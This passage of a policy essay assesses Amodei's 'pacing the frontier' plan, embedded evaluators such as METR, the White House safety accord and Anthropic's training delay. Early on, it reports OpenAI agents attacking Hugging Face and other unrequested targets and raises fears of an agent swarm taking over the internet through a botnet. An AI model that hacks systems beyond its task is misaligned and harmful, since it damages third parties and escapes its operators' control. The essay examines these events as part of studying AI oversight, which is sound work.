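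Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

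He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Current models can misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believed an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

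His plan has three steps, which need progressively wider agreement:

| Step | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress |
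| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible, with attention to how each side could verify compliance |

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who don't slow a company down but could let its rivals check that it had kept a promise to slow down. He made slowing down conditional on coordination with other developers, as the incentive explanation predicts.

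He also warned, as quoted by Berkowitz, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will "pull ahead". Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and halve their pace while China continues at full speed. China would catch up after 16 months, when the Americans would be eight months behind their original schedule. A gentler slowdown could last longer, but the total delay still could not exceed eight months without China pulling ahead.

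An eight-month lead may be realistic for at least one dangerous skill, since a Chinese model took about that long to nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If the overall lead is similar, democracies can't gain the year or two that Amodei wants without widening their lead or persuading China to slow down as well. But to the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and democracies could delay for longer.

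### Objections and replies

That Saturday, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, said a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. By regulatory capture, he meant the companies using rules to serve themselves.

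Amodei had already partly answered Sacks in the essay, where he wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better AI models could look like such an agreement. But the law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, so the legal obstacle doesn't answer the rest of Sacks's challenge.

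Sacks's test is also less conclusive than he suggested. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down might refuse to go first because it expects to lose customers and influence without changing the outcome. The incentive explanation predicts this refusal, so refusing wouldn't show that the company planned to capture regulators. Slowing down alone would be more informative, since the company would give something up whether or not anyone followed.

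In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would suit it very well.

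Whether pacing favors the leader depends on how the rules work. If every company must slow down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. If only the most advanced models are restricted, the leader bears most of the burden and the others can catch up. So it is too early to call every version of Amodei's plan self-serving. Altman's support also counts a little against the idea that pacing helps only Anthropic, since Karpf thought OpenAI was losing to it. But posting support on social media requires almost no sacrifice. Even if Amodei is completely sincere, Karpf's question about authority remains, because the public didn't choose him to decide how fast AI should develop.

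China had a different complaint, calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei's terms make this complaint understandable. He wants to work with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls, and Mowshowitz reports that he also supports three bills aimed at restraining China. To a Chinese official, this could look like being asked to accept second place permanently. These terms also make the trust dilemma harder to resolve, because China has less reason to expect restraint from a country that is working to extend its lead.

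Amodei could reply that the lead makes caution possible, and that China's government would misuse powerful AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a brief Chinese lead would do little harm, democracies could slow down for longer than Amodei allows.

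The two governments did manage some cooperation. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give the two countries some practice in sharing information that a later agreement would need, though it wouldn't require either to slow down.

### What the evaluators could publish

Anthropic began to keep its promise about evaluators within a week. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want the technology to look safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its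 own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic would be paying its own evaluator, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Korbak had been in contact with before OpenAI fired him, is a more demanding choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it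 thinks a removal was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, a wider right than the October terms gave it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

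Outsiders therefore have METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's explanation could well be true, since publishing a faster way to do AI research would speed up the whole industry. But keeping the method secret also protects Anthropic's lead, so a developer that wanted power would have removed the same passages as one that wanted safety. In Gan's model, this kind of secrecy helps keep laboratories racing.

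METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The finding is awkward for Anthropic, whose own access agreement made it possible. The review is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will accept outside scrutiny, although the evaluators can only report what they see and have no power to stop it.

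Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI was also expanding its work with outside evaluators, and describes doubts about both the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. Other companies' interest in evaluators fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but it is hard to know how much of it he caused. OpenAI had urgent reasons of its own to seek outside help after its agents broke into other companies' systems.

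### OpenAI's share sale and the White House accord

OpenAI's most visible sacrifice was its decision not to go public in 2026. Altman said in September that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. His reason makes sense, because public shareholders might punish OpenAI for delaying a product. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The postponement mostly affected people who had hoped to sell their shares, and it didn't deprive OpenAI of money for research. OpenAI might also have wanted to delay its share sale anyway after a recent series of security failures.

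Gibson reports that OpenAI also delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen its safeguards. The delay probably cost OpenAI some sales but, like Anthropic's delay of Mythos, didn't require it to slow its research.

On September 29 the companies had a chance to agree on more. Trump invited their leaders to the White House, where Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

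- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and tries to keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These are reasonable precautions, and the outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, although The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

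Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Seventeen days earlier, he had said that they would show they were insincere if they didn't slow down. That challenge was still fair, but he now praised an agreement that didn't require them to slow down.

If the signers had all been waiting for one another to slow down, this meeting was a good opportunity to discuss limiting the pace of development, since the government was present. But Trump opposed new safety rules and had just promised not to stifle AI, so the companies might not have gotten a limit even if they had asked. They were able to agree on precautions that would barely slow them down, but it's unclear whether they would have accepted a binding slowdown, because Trump didn't offer one.

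### What Anthropic did alone in November

On November 30, Amodei went further in his second essay, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier. He also described what Anthropic would do before any such law existed. The table compares three of his proposals with Anthropic's own steps, using details from Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

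| Subject | What the law would require | What Anthropic did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new frontier model to improve the next one | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | Government power to block training or deployment if safety hasn't kept up with capability | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |
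| Outside scrutiny | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Access for METR and Accenture |

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work on alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

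These steps are more informative than Anthropic's earlier sacrifices because they restrict its own research toward more powerful models. In June the company argued that slowing down alone would mostly help its rivals, but in November it slowed down alone to a limited extent.

The six-week delay was a real but moderate setback for Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose half its lead. But he wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some, though far from all, of the lost time. Some of the work done during the delay also benefits the business, since protecting model weights from theft is in the company's interest when they are worth billions.

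Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that moment by 84 days, and only if no progress occurred during them. On the same assumptions, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September, so the law is roughly adequate by Amodei's own standard, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is too short.

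Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He supports SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have replied to Alexander. The case for a company stopping alone depends largely on whether it would persuade anyone else. If its rivals carried on, they would reach the same dangers slightly later, without its safety research. If stopping alarmed governments into acting, it could achieve much more than a 14-day wait. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he expects great benefits from AI.

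Amodei's legal proposals are also evidence about whether Anthropic wants only the rules that suit it. The leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws, but in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A power to block training would threaten Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, and a 60-day wait for unusually capable models would burden the leading developer most. A company that cared only about protecting its lead over other American developers would not choose these rules. But they are still proposals, and Anthropic will show how much it wants them when Congress starts to write the details.

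### Whether development slowed

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing new products after the September statements. Basu reports that on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, about eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

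These releases are weak evidence that the promises were empty, because both companies had probably done much of the work on their November models before September 12. Anthropic postponed a training run that was due to start in November, so any effect on its public models will probably appear in 2027. The releases are better evidence that the companies didn't hold back nearly finished models, which they could have done if they had thought the danger urgent enough.

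Public releases may also reveal little about the real pace of development. A company could release nothing for months while its internal models helped to build their successors, the process that worried Amodei. To find out whether development has slowed, outsiders need to know how much AI is speeding up the companies' research, and METR's evidence on that question is mostly what Anthropic removed.

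### Which predictions held

The incentive explanation predicted the events of the autumn fairly well. Leaders who had competed fiercely for years endorsed a joint slowdown within hours, then signed an accord that did not slow any developer down. OpenAI postponed a share sale and a launch, but kept raising money and released another leading model in November. It is less clear why Anthropic delayed its next training run, since competition alone gave it no reason to.

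The safety explanation predicts both Anthropic's delay and its decision to let METR publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic accepted the disadvantages of both before its rivals had to. But the waiting period it offered was less than a quarter of the one Amodei thinks the law should require. This suggests that the company will make sacrifices for safety on its own, but only to the extent that it can stay near the front.

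The power explanation fits most closely on China. Amodei's plan lets democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows, and tries to extend that lead through export controls. But a developer who sincerely feared an authoritarian victory would want the same terms. The power explanation fits less well on competition within the United States, where Amodei proposed limits that would burden the leading company most.

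Politics makes all of this harder to interpret. The September statements came less than two months before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. A company with any of the three motives would have wanted to look careful that autumn. Anthropic announced its training delay after the elections and after it had gone public, so neither the elections nor the share sale explains it well. But by then a new Congress was due to take office, and calls for restrictions on AI were growing.

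A few months is also too short a period to judge by, because these companies have endorsed the idea of a binding slowdown that they could verify, but nobody has yet offered them one. Anthropic also has not faced its hardest choice, which is whether to extend the delay if OpenAI pulls clearly ahead. Extending it then would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic values safety above its position in the race.
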